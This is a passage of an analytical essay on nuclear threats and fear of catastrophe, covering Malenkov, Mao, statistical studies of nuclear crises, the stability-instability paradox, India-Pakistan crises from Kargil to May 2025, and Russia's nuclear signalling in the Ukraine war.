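Khrushchev and his allies were also removing a rival, and Malenkov's statement took up only two paragraphs in a long list of charges. The Central Committee accused him of having been close to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief the leadership had executed in 1953, and of having backed Beria's proposal to give up socialism in East Germany. It also blamed him for the poor state of agriculture, favouring consumer goods over heavy industry and seeking easy popularity. By then his remark about civilization was ten months old and he had stopped repeating it. According to Khrushchev himself, Malenkov protested that his colleagues had looked at the speech before he gave it.

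All this suggests that they used the remark mainly as ammunition. But they made the argument about blackmail in private, where they had no foreign audience to impress, so they presumably believed it or expected the Central Committee to. The argument also helped Khrushchev, who wanted to put heavy industry first because it produced artillery, aircraft and hydrogen bombs. Such spending would have been harder to justify to people who thought nobody could survive the war it was for.

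Malenkov resigned as premier and became minister of electric power stations. His public statement cited his inexperience and the state of agriculture, and did not mention nuclear war. He told the party meeting that the statement would differ from the real reasons partly because "the international situation has to be considered". The leaders may have wanted to hide a dispute about how much to fear nuclear war. But he also left out Beria and Germany, so ordinary secrecy could also explain the omission.

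Nothing in these documents shows that Malenkov's statement made any opponent bolder. Khrushchev said that enemies abroad had seized on it, but he named no demand or threat that followed, so the harm was a prediction.

Within a few years Soviet leaders were saying much the same as Malenkov. In February 1956 Khrushchev told a party congress that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. In 1962 he warned Castro against starting a thermonuclear war. The Soviet party argued in an open letter to the Chinese communists in July 1963 that an atomic bomb kills workers and capitalists alike. Gorbachev and Reagan jointly declared at Geneva in November 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. By the 1960s Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Soviet leaders may have found it easier to admit that a war would be a catastrophe once American leaders had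 as much to fear from it.

### Mao's paper tiger

Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese communists, publicly refused to fear the American bomb. In August 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, and it was supporting Mao's opponents in the Chinese civil war. The journalist Anna Louise Strong asked him what would happen if the Americans used the bomb on the Soviet Union. Mao called the bomb "a paper tiger which the U.S. reactionaries use to scare people" (*Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong*, 1946). He acknowledged it was a weapon of mass slaughter, but argued that people, not one or two new weapons, decide the outcome of a war.

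Mao went further on 28 January 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan, in a conversation with Finland's first ambassador to China, who was presenting his credentials. Mao's *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955), the official record, gives the main points. In the passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), Mao said that the United States could not annihilate a nation of 600 million people with its "small stack of atom bombs", and that even if the bombs blew up the Earth, it would hardly matter to the universe.

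Mao could expect a diplomat to pass this on. By 23 February the American columnist Joseph Alsop had reported the conversation from Taipei. American officials summarised his report in a briefing for the National Security Council, which the CIA later released as *Alsop Report of Mao Tse-tung's Conversation with Finnish Ambassador* (1955).

China had no nuclear weapons, so Mao could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation, but he could make American threats look useless by persuading Washington that China's D was lower than it seemed. Meanwhile, his government was trying to get the weapon he dismissed. Three days after Mao met the ambassador, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Chinese cabinet that the country needed to "master atomic energy" (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955). China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and its government still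 called the atom bomb a paper tiger afterwards. UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) cited specialists who thought Mao did consider nuclear weapons dangerous.

Mao made his most notorious remarks in Moscow on 18 November 1957, to delegates from communist parties around the world. According to an *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he suggested that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said that this was probably too few and that half or more might die. He said the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover in fifty or a hundred years.

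In the same speech, Mao called the prospect "very scary" and said the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace. He told the delegates that China had only grenades and would depend on the Soviet Union's bomb if war came. In his *Remarks at Meeting for Representatives of Communist and Workers' Parties in Moscow* (1957), from the same day, he called reactionaries paper tigers but advised taking them seriously. These statements could come from a leader who was calm about nuclear war, or from one who was worried and thought it unwise to show it.

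His allies had reason to dislike either possibility. If Mao meant what he said, he might drag them into a war that he expected to survive. A small communist country in central Europe could hardly count on surviving it, even if half of humanity did. ZNetwork's *China Russia and the Bomb* reports Khrushchev's recollection that the speech startled its audience. The Soviet Union had agreed only a month earlier to give China a prototype atomic bomb, and Soviet officials began to doubt that this was wise. They withdrew the offer in 1959, though by then the two governments were quarrelling about much else. Khrushchev wrote his account after that quarrel and had a motive to make Mao sound reckless, but the translation supports its substance.

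Mao's stance therefore lost China some of its ally's trust. It is less clear what China gained. American leaders did not use nuclear weapons against China in the 1950s, but they had other reasons for restraint. Appearing indifferent to nuclear war also carries the same danger as Nixon's "madman" act, because an enemy may decide it is safer to strike first.

The 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union was a harder test. After months of clashes and hints of a Soviet nuclear strike, China agreed to talks. Its leaders left Beijing that October because they feared a surprise attack. So after 23 years of calling the bomb a paper tiger, Chinese leaders were still susceptible to nuclear threats, and Moscow still thought such threats could work.

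### Bigger arsenals and greater resolve

Political scientists have used statistics to try to find out what determines who wins nuclear crises. Kroenig describes an old dispute over whether the advantage comes from having the larger arsenal or from being more willing to risk nuclear war. In his own theory, a larger arsenal increases that willingness, because a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent should suffer less in a war and can therefore run a greater risk. In the example, nuclear superiority lowers D.

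Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested this on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to achieve its goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found no such benefit in a larger set of more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001, in which a state demanded something and backed the demand with military force. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are a poor tool for seizing territory, and using them to punish an opponent would have severe consequences for the state that used them.

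The two studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig counted a state as successful if it achieved its goals in a crisis, which could mean that it deterred its opponent. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellence. A nuclear advantage could help a state deter an opponent but do little to help it compel one.

Downes and Glaser (2024) examine the weaknesses of both studies in detail in *Compelling with the Bomb*. Both studies' statistics test whether having nuclear weapons, or having more of them, goes along with success, rather than testing the effect of nuclear threats themselves. Downes and Glaser argue that nuclear weapons had no bearing on the outcome of most of the crises that Kroenig and similar researchers count. Kroenig's 52 pairings also come from only 20 crises, so they provide much less evidence than 52 separate cases would.

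Glaser had already objected to Kroenig's theory in a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum. He argued that even the smaller arsenal may be able to cause the stronger state's society to collapse, and that a state expecting to collapse would care little that its enemy would suffer more. Belief in a world-ending war strengthens this objection, because if both governments think any nuclear war would destroy everything, a lead in warheads does not make either more willing to risk one.

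In their own count, Downes and Glaser found only ten threats since 1945, in nine cases, to use nuclear weapons unless an opponent changed course. They judged that three plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, those in the Cuban crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept the last two as successes but call the Soviet one "feeble". Three successes out of ten is 30 percent, but with so few threats, a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent would be consistent with that result.

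The more serious difficulty is that governments choose which crises to enter. A state that knows it is more afraid than its rival will usually concede early or avoid the dispute, so there is no crisis to count. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes, everyone knows that one side is much more afraid, and that side gives way before a crisis begins. In the other 20, the two sides are about equally afraid, and each wins about half the time. A researcher who studied only those 20 would conclude that unequal fear made no difference, although it had settled the other 80.

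Downes and Glaser think something like this happens in most nuclear crises. The governments still in a crisis after it escalates tend to be similarly strong and committed, so outsiders cannot predict the winner from what was known at the start. The outcome depends on how much each side reveals about its stakes during the crisis. The exception is a threat that takes its target by surprise, as in Japan in 1945. A large nuclear advantage can then matter directly, because the target had no chance to weigh nuclear weapons before entering the conflict.

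Fanlo and Sukin, whose 2023 study Downes and Glaser summarise, expect this selection to favour weaker states. A state with a small arsenal that stays in a crisis against a much stronger state probably cares a great deal about the outcome, while its opponent may have little at stake. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting results partly to disagreement among scholars about how nuclear crises work. Some expect nuclear danger to make states cautious about any use of force, while others think nuclear threats are too hard to believe to have much influence. If both kinds of crisis occur, an average across all crises may not describe either kind accurately.

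None of these data sets records how frightened anyone was, so the statistics are weak evidence about the effects of unequal fear. They do count against the simpler idea that a government can reliably get its way by having more bombs.

### Frightening only one's own people

Suppose two rival governments both put their loss in a war at 9, and one convinces its own people and officials that the loss would be 99. The highest risk that government can accept in a crisis falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while its rival's stays at 10 percent. It will now give up in the second round, and a rival that knows this has a reason to start more disputes.

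The frightened government may still be better off for conceding. It has given up a prize worth 1 and avoided as much as a 43 percent chance of war. Even if its warning was exaggerated and the real loss from war is only 9, a 43 percent chance of war means an expected loss of about 3.9. Conceding works less well if each concession leads to another demand. If standing firm once would have stopped the demands, the government is worse off by about the fourth concession.

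Public fear matters in a crisis only if it reaches the people who make the decisions or those who can restrain them. Elected leaders are more exposed to it than rulers who control the press. TIME wrote in 1954 that Soviet leaders had kept their people ignorant of the horrors of atomic war. Despite this censorship, the leaders themselves knew what the weapons could do and worried about one another's nerves.

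A government that wants its people to understand the danger can reduce the disadvantage by making sure the same information reaches its rival. Sagan relied on scientists in both superpowers to do this with nuclear winter. Some Russian commentators propose a more one-sided approach of making Western countries afraid of nuclear war again. The government can also tell its people why a particular prize matters, since a state that values the prize at 10 and its loss at 99 will accept a risk of about 9 percent, almost as much as its unfrightened rival will.

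Keeping people ignorant of the danger preserves a government's bargaining position, but it can do far more harm than frightening them. If the real loss is 99 and both governments have persuaded themselves that it is 9, they may run a 43 percent chance of losing 99 over a prize worth 1.

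## Smaller wars between nuclear-armed states

A nuclear-armed state can attack a nuclear-armed rival without using or even mentioning its nuclear weapons. It can seize a mountain ridge, bomb a training camp or arm a rebel group. The rival must then decide whether a stronger response is worth the risk of nuclear war. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about whether fear of nuclear war makes such attacks more common or less.

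### Snyder's paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in a 1965 essay that nuclear weapons can make smaller wars more common. When two rivals are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, neither will start a nuclear war on purpose, and each knows this about the other. A government planning a small attack can therefore expect its victim to tolerate it or to fight back with conventional weapons only. If the attacker likes its chances in that smaller fight, nuclear weapons no longer deter it. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) quotes Snyder's conclusion that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance". Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

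During the Cold War the argument mostly concerned Western Europe, which the Soviet army might invade if Moscow believed the West would never retaliate with nuclear weapons. One remedy was to strengthen conventional forces, and another was to make the nuclear balance less stable on purpose, for instance by relying more on battlefield nuclear weapons. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* points out that both alliances spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault, and that neither trusted its opponent to show restraint. So governments took the danger seriously, although neither side attacked.

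### Why fear might prevent small wars too

Snyder's argument is weakest in assuming that a small war would stay small. Robert Jervis, who helped develop the paradox, came to doubt it for this reason, and D'Ambruoso also thinks that the possibility of uncontrolled escalation is often enough to deter an attack. On this view, we should expect nuclear-armed rivals to avoid fighting each other at all.

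Both predictions follow from the attacker's break-even probability, B / (B + C), which is the highest acceptable value of e, the chance that a limited attack leads to a nuclear war. With B at 1 and C at 99, that limit is 1 percent, so an attacker that puts e at 2 percent should hold back. If both sides come to believe that a nuclear war would end civilization, and C rises to 9,999, the limit drops to 0.01 percent. If the belief also makes both governments so careful that e falls below the new limit, the attack becomes worthwhile, as Snyder predicts. If e falls only to 0.1 percent, the attack is a worse idea than before. Accidents and angry leaders make it hard for e to fall two-hundredfold, which favours the opposite prediction.

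Robert Powell's 2015 model attributes small wars to a real danger of nuclear war, whereas Snyder's account attributes them to the absence of that danger. In Powell's model, using more force improves an attacker's chances of winning but also makes nuclear war more likely. A strong state may then be afraid to use its full strength, and a weaker state that cares more about the dispute can exploit that fear. Powell's example is Pakistan, which can make small attacks over Kashmir because India is afraid to respond with a large one.

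All of these theories expect nuclear-armed states to be careful once they are fighting, so showing that a war stayed limited does not help to choose between them. It is more useful to know why the attacker started the war. If Snyder is right, the attacker's leaders should have felt safe from nuclear war, and attacks should become more common as both arsenals become more secure. If Powell is right, the attacker should usually be the weaker side, and should have counted on its opponent's fear of escalation. If Jervis is right, leaders should have turned down even small attacks they expected to win. Records of attacks that leaders considered and rejected would be the best evidence, but governments seldom release them.

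### Counting wars

Without such records, political scientists have compared how often different pairs of states fight. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that these pairs took more risks in lesser disputes. This is what the paradox predicts. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars were more likely.

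*Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) gives the totals for war in data on pairs of states worldwide, with one observation per pair per year.

| Pairs | Pair-years | Pair-years with a war | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 454,814 | 62 | 13.6 |

The count of zero wars is much weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war than it looks. At the rate of the other pairs, 805 pair-years would produce only about 0.11 wars, so there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons made no difference. The average pair is a poor comparison because nuclear-armed states include some bitter rivals. But nuclear-armed pairs would have to go to war at about 27 times the average rate before zero wars became surprising by the usual 5 percent standard.

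The zero also depends on leaving out the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, which killed more than 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. If Kargil were included, the nuclear-armed pairs would have a rate of one in 805, about nine times the rate for the other pairs.

*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found that pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have smaller clashes. Bell and Miller contrast this with earlier work, which implied that such pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war.

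A number that large is a sign of a problem called separation. The usual statistical models estimate the effect that best fits the data. If one group has no wars, the best fit is an infinitely strong effect, and the software reports whatever huge number it has reached when it stops. Bell and Miller used a correction that keeps the estimate finite. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that this correction often gives a smaller effect, with more certainty, than even a very sceptical researcher should assume.

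Beiser-McGrath shows that the correction can reverse the result. In the simplest case it amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. The nuclear-armed pairs fought no wars in the data, but the correction gives them half a war in 806 pair-years, a rate about four and a half times that of the other pairs. (Beiser-McGrath says six times, using rounded figures.) So we can't tell from the data on wars whether nuclear weapons prevent them, and the two studies differ largely in how they handle a cell with no wars.

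They differ on smaller clashes for another reason. Bell and Miller accounted for whether a pair of states had fought before, which matters because rivals are more likely both to clash and to build nuclear weapons. A study that leaves out the earlier rivalry may wrongly attribute the clashes to the weapons. Bell and Miller still found more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons, which they thought happened because nuclear-armed states come to want more. *Does the bomb really embolden* reanalyses their data and finds that result fragile, but finds stronger evidence that the weapons deter attacks.

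Counting only direct clashes may also miss much of the fighting. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between states that both have nuclear weapons. This fits a version of the paradox in which rivals fight through others because fighting each other is too dangerous. It could also be because the superpowers had both large arsenals and allies to arm all over the world.

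### Looking for a fairer comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith object to comparing nuclear rivals with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight. Many nuclear-armed pairs are irrelevant for the same reason. Britain and France, for example, are allies, and 25 of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data had no conflict at all.

Bailo and Goldsmith instead built an artificial comparison case for each of three rivalries to estimate what would have happened if the second state had not acquired nuclear weapons. Each case is a weighted mixture of other pairs of states with a similar earlier history of conflict. The one for India and Pakistan is 57 percent Egypt and Israel and 32 percent Greece and Turkey, with small shares of two Latin American pairs. They scored each year's conflict from 0 to 6, according to hostility and deaths, and averaged the scores over five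 years.

Conflict between India and Pakistan rose clearly above that of the twin after 1990, the year from which the study counts Pakistan as a nuclear power. Conflict between China and India did not rise after India became a nuclear power in 1988. Conflict between the United States and North Korea also did not rise after 2006, although Powell's theory predicts that it should have. Bailo and Goldsmith find little support for the paradox as a general rule, and suspect that scholars find it convincing partly because they keep studying India and Pakistan, the case that fits.

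The evidence from the other two pairs is thin. The data end in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first nuclear test. They exclude the 46 South Korean sailors who died in 2010 when a torpedo sank their ship, because the pair under study was the United States and North Korea. In June 2020, after the data end, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. They fought mostly with clubs and stones because the two countries had agreed not to use guns near the border.

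Even the result for India and Pakistan has other explanations. An insurgency against Indian rule broke out in Kashmir in the late 1980s, at about the time Pakistan acquired the bomb, and would probably have increased tension anyway. The scale also gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the top score for deaths, so Kargil gets the same score as the far larger war of 1971. The scale can therefore show that fighting became more frequent, but not whether the wars became smaller.

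### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and a military boundary called the Line of Control divides the region between them. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had secretly crossed the line and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, above the main road to India's far north. Pakistan at first said the soldiers were Kashmiri fighters.

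India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft. On 31 May 1999 Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. India kept retaking the posts but ordered its pilots and soldiers not to cross the line, which made the fighting slower and bloodier for its own troops. On 4 July, with India winning and the United States refusing to support Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed in Washington to withdraw.

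Scholars still dispute why India stayed on its own side. Paul Kapur, a scholar of South Asian security, cites V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief at the time, who said that India wanted international support and thought restraint would win it. Malik had some reason, though, to prefer an explanation that did not involve fear. Sumit Ganguly, another specialist, finds Malik's account implausible because the Indian public was angry and an election was coming. He concludes that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons held the government back, but admits that this is an inference. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also credits nuclear deterrence with preventing a full-scale war. Bailo and Goldsmith see no way to decide between the two explanations on the available evidence.

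A comparison with 1965 gives Ganguly some support. That August, Pakistan also sent disguised fighters into Indian Kashmir, and followed them with tanks. India responded by invading Pakistan towards Lahore, which it did not do in 1999, when both countries had nuclear weapons. The comparison is less helpful to Snyder, because Pakistan attacked in 1965 without nuclear weapons to protect it.

Evidence that the bomb encouraged Pakistan in 1999 is also weak. Kapur quotes Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, saying that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a way to deter India from war. As Bailo and Goldsmith point out, wanting a deterrent is different from feeling free to attack, and Bhutto was not in power in 1999. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the Pakistani army during the war, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were not yet operational and dismissed talk of preparations to use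 them. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, had written that American intelligence saw such preparations. If Musharraf was right, his planners had less nuclear protection than outsiders assumed. But India could not be sure of that, and its uncertainty may have protected Pakistan anyway.

### The air strikes of 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot, the first time India had bombed undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971.

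Pakistan's military spokesman announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The spokesman told reporters he hoped they knew what this meant. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian military posts in Kashmir and shot down an Indian fighter. Pakistan captured the pilot and sent him home two days later, and neither side attacked again from the air.

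India went ahead with its strike and Pakistan hit back, although both had nuclear weapons. Both stopped once they could claim success at home, India for showing that it would bomb Pakistan and Pakistan for shooting down a plane. Pakistan said that its bombs had missed the Indian posts on purpose, to show what it could do without forcing India to respond.

The crisis may have come closer to disaster than either public knew. Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state during the crisis, wrote in his 2023 memoir that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. When Pompeo called the head of Pakistan's army, the general denied it and said he feared India was preparing its own. Pompeo had an interest in making his diplomacy look important, but if his account is accurate, each government feared an attack that the other may never have considered. India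 also shot down one of its own helicopters in the confusion, killing seven people.

### May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India also suspended the treaty that shares the Indus rivers, on which most of Pakistan's farming depends. Pakistan replied that stopping its water would be an act of war, to which it would respond with the full range of its national power. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said more plainly on 28 April that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was directly threatened.

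On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites that it described as militant bases, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagree about how many. Over the next three days they attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority. Asif then said no such meeting had taken place or was planned, and called nuclear use a very distant possibility. A ceasefire followed within hours.

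President Trump took credit for the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly after a call from the Pakistani side. Both governments have a stake in their accounts, which affect who seems to have backed down. Pakistan may have made the announcement about the National Command Authority to get the Americans to act faster, since it alarmed them and committed Pakistan to nothing.

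### The claim to have called Pakistan's bluff

In a speech on 12 May, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would no longer tolerate nuclear blackmail. Many Indian commentators went further and said that India had exposed Pakistan's nuclear threats as a bluff. As the economist Jean Drèze describes their reasoning in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path* (2025), Pakistan will never use nuclear weapons because India would answer with a devastating second strike, so India can safely carry out conventional attacks anywhere in Pakistan at any time. This reasoning turns Snyder's paradox into a policy and shows how the prospect of catastrophe can make a nuclear threat look empty.

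Before 2019 many people assumed that bombing Pakistan proper would carry an intolerable nuclear risk, and Pakistan benefited from that assumption. India has now disproved it by bombing Pakistan proper twice. Yielding to a threat that does not exist is one of the two errors in judging a threat, and Indian officials can fairly say that they have stopped making it.

But calling a bluff means doing what the threat forbids, and India did not do that. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, told two visiting Italian physicists what might lead Pakistan to use them. His examples were India conquering a large part of the country, destroying a large part of its army or air force, strangling its economy, or destabilising it politically. Indian troops took no territory in 2019 or 2025. The strikes of May 2025 damaged air bases without destroying the air force, and suspending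 the river treaty did not immediately cut off the water. Asif's condition, a direct threat to Pakistan's existence, was never met. (Western governments that sent arms to Ukraine faced a similar puzzle about which Russian threats they had really tested.)

Pakistani officials therefore see May 2025 as a success for deterrence. In their account, the air force defeated the first attack, missiles answered the later ones, and nuclear weapons served their main purpose by preventing an invasion. This account has some support. After a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, Indian officers worked on plans for rapid, shallow invasions of Pakistan. Pakistan developed a short-range nuclear missile to deter such invasions, and India has since used aircraft, missiles and drones instead of tanks. India may also have had other reasons, since air strikes are quicker and risk fewer Indian lives. Even so,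 it seems to still believe the nuclear threat and to choose attacks that are less likely to trigger it.

Drèze also argues that India's position contradicts itself. Its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, argued after the fighting that nuclear weapons were unsafe in Pakistan's "irresponsible" hands, yet the claim that India can safely call Pakistan's nuclear bluff assumes that Pakistani leaders will always act responsibly. Someone could hold both views by fearing theft or an accident while trusting the leaders to stay calm. But a war would make theft, accidents and panic more likely, so it would still be hard to consider the next attack safe.

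### Why one survival proves little

Suppose an Indian official thinks it equally likely that Pakistan's nuclear threat is a pure bluff and that it carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear use in each crisis. After one crisis without nuclear use, the official should put the chance of a bluff at 53 percent. That rises to 58 percent after three such crises and 74 percent after ten. The estimate rises slowly because even a risk as frightening as 10 percent would lead to no nuclear use in about nine crises out of ten.

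Small risks add up over repeated crises. Drèze writes that if the game continues, doomsday "is bound to arrive sooner or later". That is true only if the risk in each crisis stays above some minimum, and governments can reduce that risk by learning from their mistakes. But they can also learn the wrong lesson. India and Pakistan each claim to have won in both 2019 and 2025, which gives each a reason to be bolder.

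India's attacks have gone steadily further, so the crises are not repeats of the same test, as the official's calculation assumes. In 1999 Indian forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. In 2016 Indian soldiers raided militant camps just across it, in 2019 Indian aircraft bombed Pakistan proper, and in 2025 India struck Pakistan's Punjab province and air bases. If there is a point at which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, each crisis has shown only that it lies beyond the latest attack. Pakistani leaders themselves may not know where it is.

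General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, said at the end of May 2025 that neither side had moved towards nuclear weapons during that month's fighting, but that nobody could rule out a miscalculation in a future crisis. He expected the next war to cover the whole of both countries. He had an obvious interest in frightening India and getting outsiders to mediate, but mistakes do happen, even in calm periods. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. In May 2025, with missiles already landing on its air bases, Pakistan would have had little reason to believe that such a launch was an accident.

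## Russia's nuclear threats in the war against Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Russian officials have made such threats ever since, and Perkovich cites a Voice of America count of 135 by 17 December 2024. Most were vague. According to a chronology of the war's first three years, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Our work has been featured in Ukraine*, Russia mostly tried to make escalation seem more likely and made few explicit threats tied to a demand.

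*The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War*, a RAND study (Reif 2026), lists three aims behind the threats: to deter Western intervention, limit outside support for Ukraine, and compel Ukraine to surrender. From September 2022, Russia also used the threats to protect the Ukrainian land it had annexed. Their results varied widely by aim.

### Keeping NATO troops out

No NATO country has sent its army to fight Russia in Ukraine. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, concludes that Russia's threats deterred direct intervention. Dimitri Minic, a historian at the French research institute Ifri, largely agrees in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (2025), but he points out that the United States had said before the invasion that it would not send troops. Putin's warning on the first day of the invasion therefore cannot have caused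 that decision. Russia's arsenal probably did influence it, since President Joe Biden explained in March 2022 that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. This fits McGeorge Bundy's idea of existential deterrence, which holds that nuclear weapons deter by existing, even without explicit threats.

Three days into the war, Putin placed Russia's strategic nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime". Western governments had just cut several Russian banks off from the main international payments network and frozen Russian assets, and Putin cited "hostile economic measures" as a reason. Russian doctrine did not make sanctions a ground for nuclear threats. Western governments kept the sanctions and added more.

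In February 2024 President Emmanuel Macron of France said he would not rule out sending ground troops to Ukraine. Putin answered with new nuclear warnings, and in May Russia practised using tactical nuclear weapons, its first officially announced exercise of this kind since the Soviet Union collapsed. No French troops went to fight, but several allies had rejected Macron's idea within a day, before Putin's warnings. In 2025, when European governments discussed stationing troops in Ukraine as part of a security guarantee, Putin said those troops would be legitimate targets.

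Nobody has tested Russia's threat against NATO troops, so it may be a bluff or serious. Minic thinks Russia would probably respond to a small defensive force with a conventional missile strike on the troops or a related base.

### Limiting arms supplies

Western governments have repeatedly tested Russia's threats over arms supplies to Ukraine. Many of these threats came from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. The table is based on Minic's chronology.

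| Western step | Russian warning | What the West did | What Russia then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tanks | January 2023: Medvedev says a nuclear power's defeat could trigger nuclear war | Agreed that month to send them | Suspended New START in February |
| F-16 fighters | July 2023: the foreign minister warns of "catastrophic consequences" | The United States approved them in August | Withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in November |
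| Long-range missiles | September 2022: the foreign ministry calls American deliveries a "red line" | Britain and France sent theirs in 2023, and Ukraine fired its first American ones that October | The test ban step followed these deliveries too |
| Strikes inside Russia with American weapons | June 2024: Putin says Russia may change its nuclear doctrine | Allowed them near the border in May and June, and with long-range missiles in November | Published a new doctrine and fired a new missile in November |

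None of the Russian steps in the table harmed a NATO country, and some may not have been responses. In March 2023, for example, Putin said Russia would put tactical nuclear weapons in its ally Belarus. News reports linked this to a British plan to supply depleted uranium ammunition, but Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia, thinks Putin was only giving dates for a long-established plan.

The threats probably slowed weapons deliveries. Thirteen months passed between the "red line" warning and the first Ukrainian launch of American long-range missiles, and another thirteen before Washington let Ukraine fire them into Russia. In *Russian nuclear intimidation*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Giles (2023) calls such constraints a substantial success for Russia and notes that Western leaders explicitly cited the risk of escalation as a reason for withholding important weapons. Their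 statements are the best evidence that the threats mattered. But Western armies also had small stocks, Ukrainians needed training, and a dispute in Congress held up American aid for months, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from fear.

### Making Ukraine give in

Russia's nuclear threats have not made Ukraine surrender or visibly made it more cautious. In March 2022, days after Ukraine rejected parts of a Russian peace plan, Russia fired its Kinzhal missile in combat for the first time. The Kinzhal can carry a nuclear warhead, but those fired then had conventional ones. Minic finds that these strikes did not have the effect Russia wanted. Ukraine has since damaged or destroyed roughly 20 to 30 percent of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and 10 to 20 percent of its long-range bombers.

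This was compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence. Ukraine also has far more to lose by yielding than its suppliers do, so a threat that slows them could still fail against Ukraine. If Ukrainians think losing their independence would be half as bad as a nuclear attack, they should resist any threat that is less than 50 percent likely to be real. If a supplier thinks a nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a weapon, it should give way once the threat is more than 0.1 percent likely to be real.

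Russia seems to have understood this, because it aimed many of its threats at Ukraine's supporters. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked bombers and facilities belonging to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Moscow warned the Trump administration of the risk of a "nuclear confrontation", and American officials quickly denied any involvement in the attack. Ukraine continued to strike deep inside Russia.

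### Annexed land and the autumn of 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops drove the Russian army out of most of the Kharkiv region and threatened to trap a large Russian force near the southern city of Kherson. On 21 September Putin called up reservists and said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if its territorial integrity was threatened. "This is not a bluff," he added, as translated in Kirby's *What Putin's Latest Threats Mean for the Risk of Nuclear War*. At the end of the month Russia annexed four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, although Ukraine still held parts of them.

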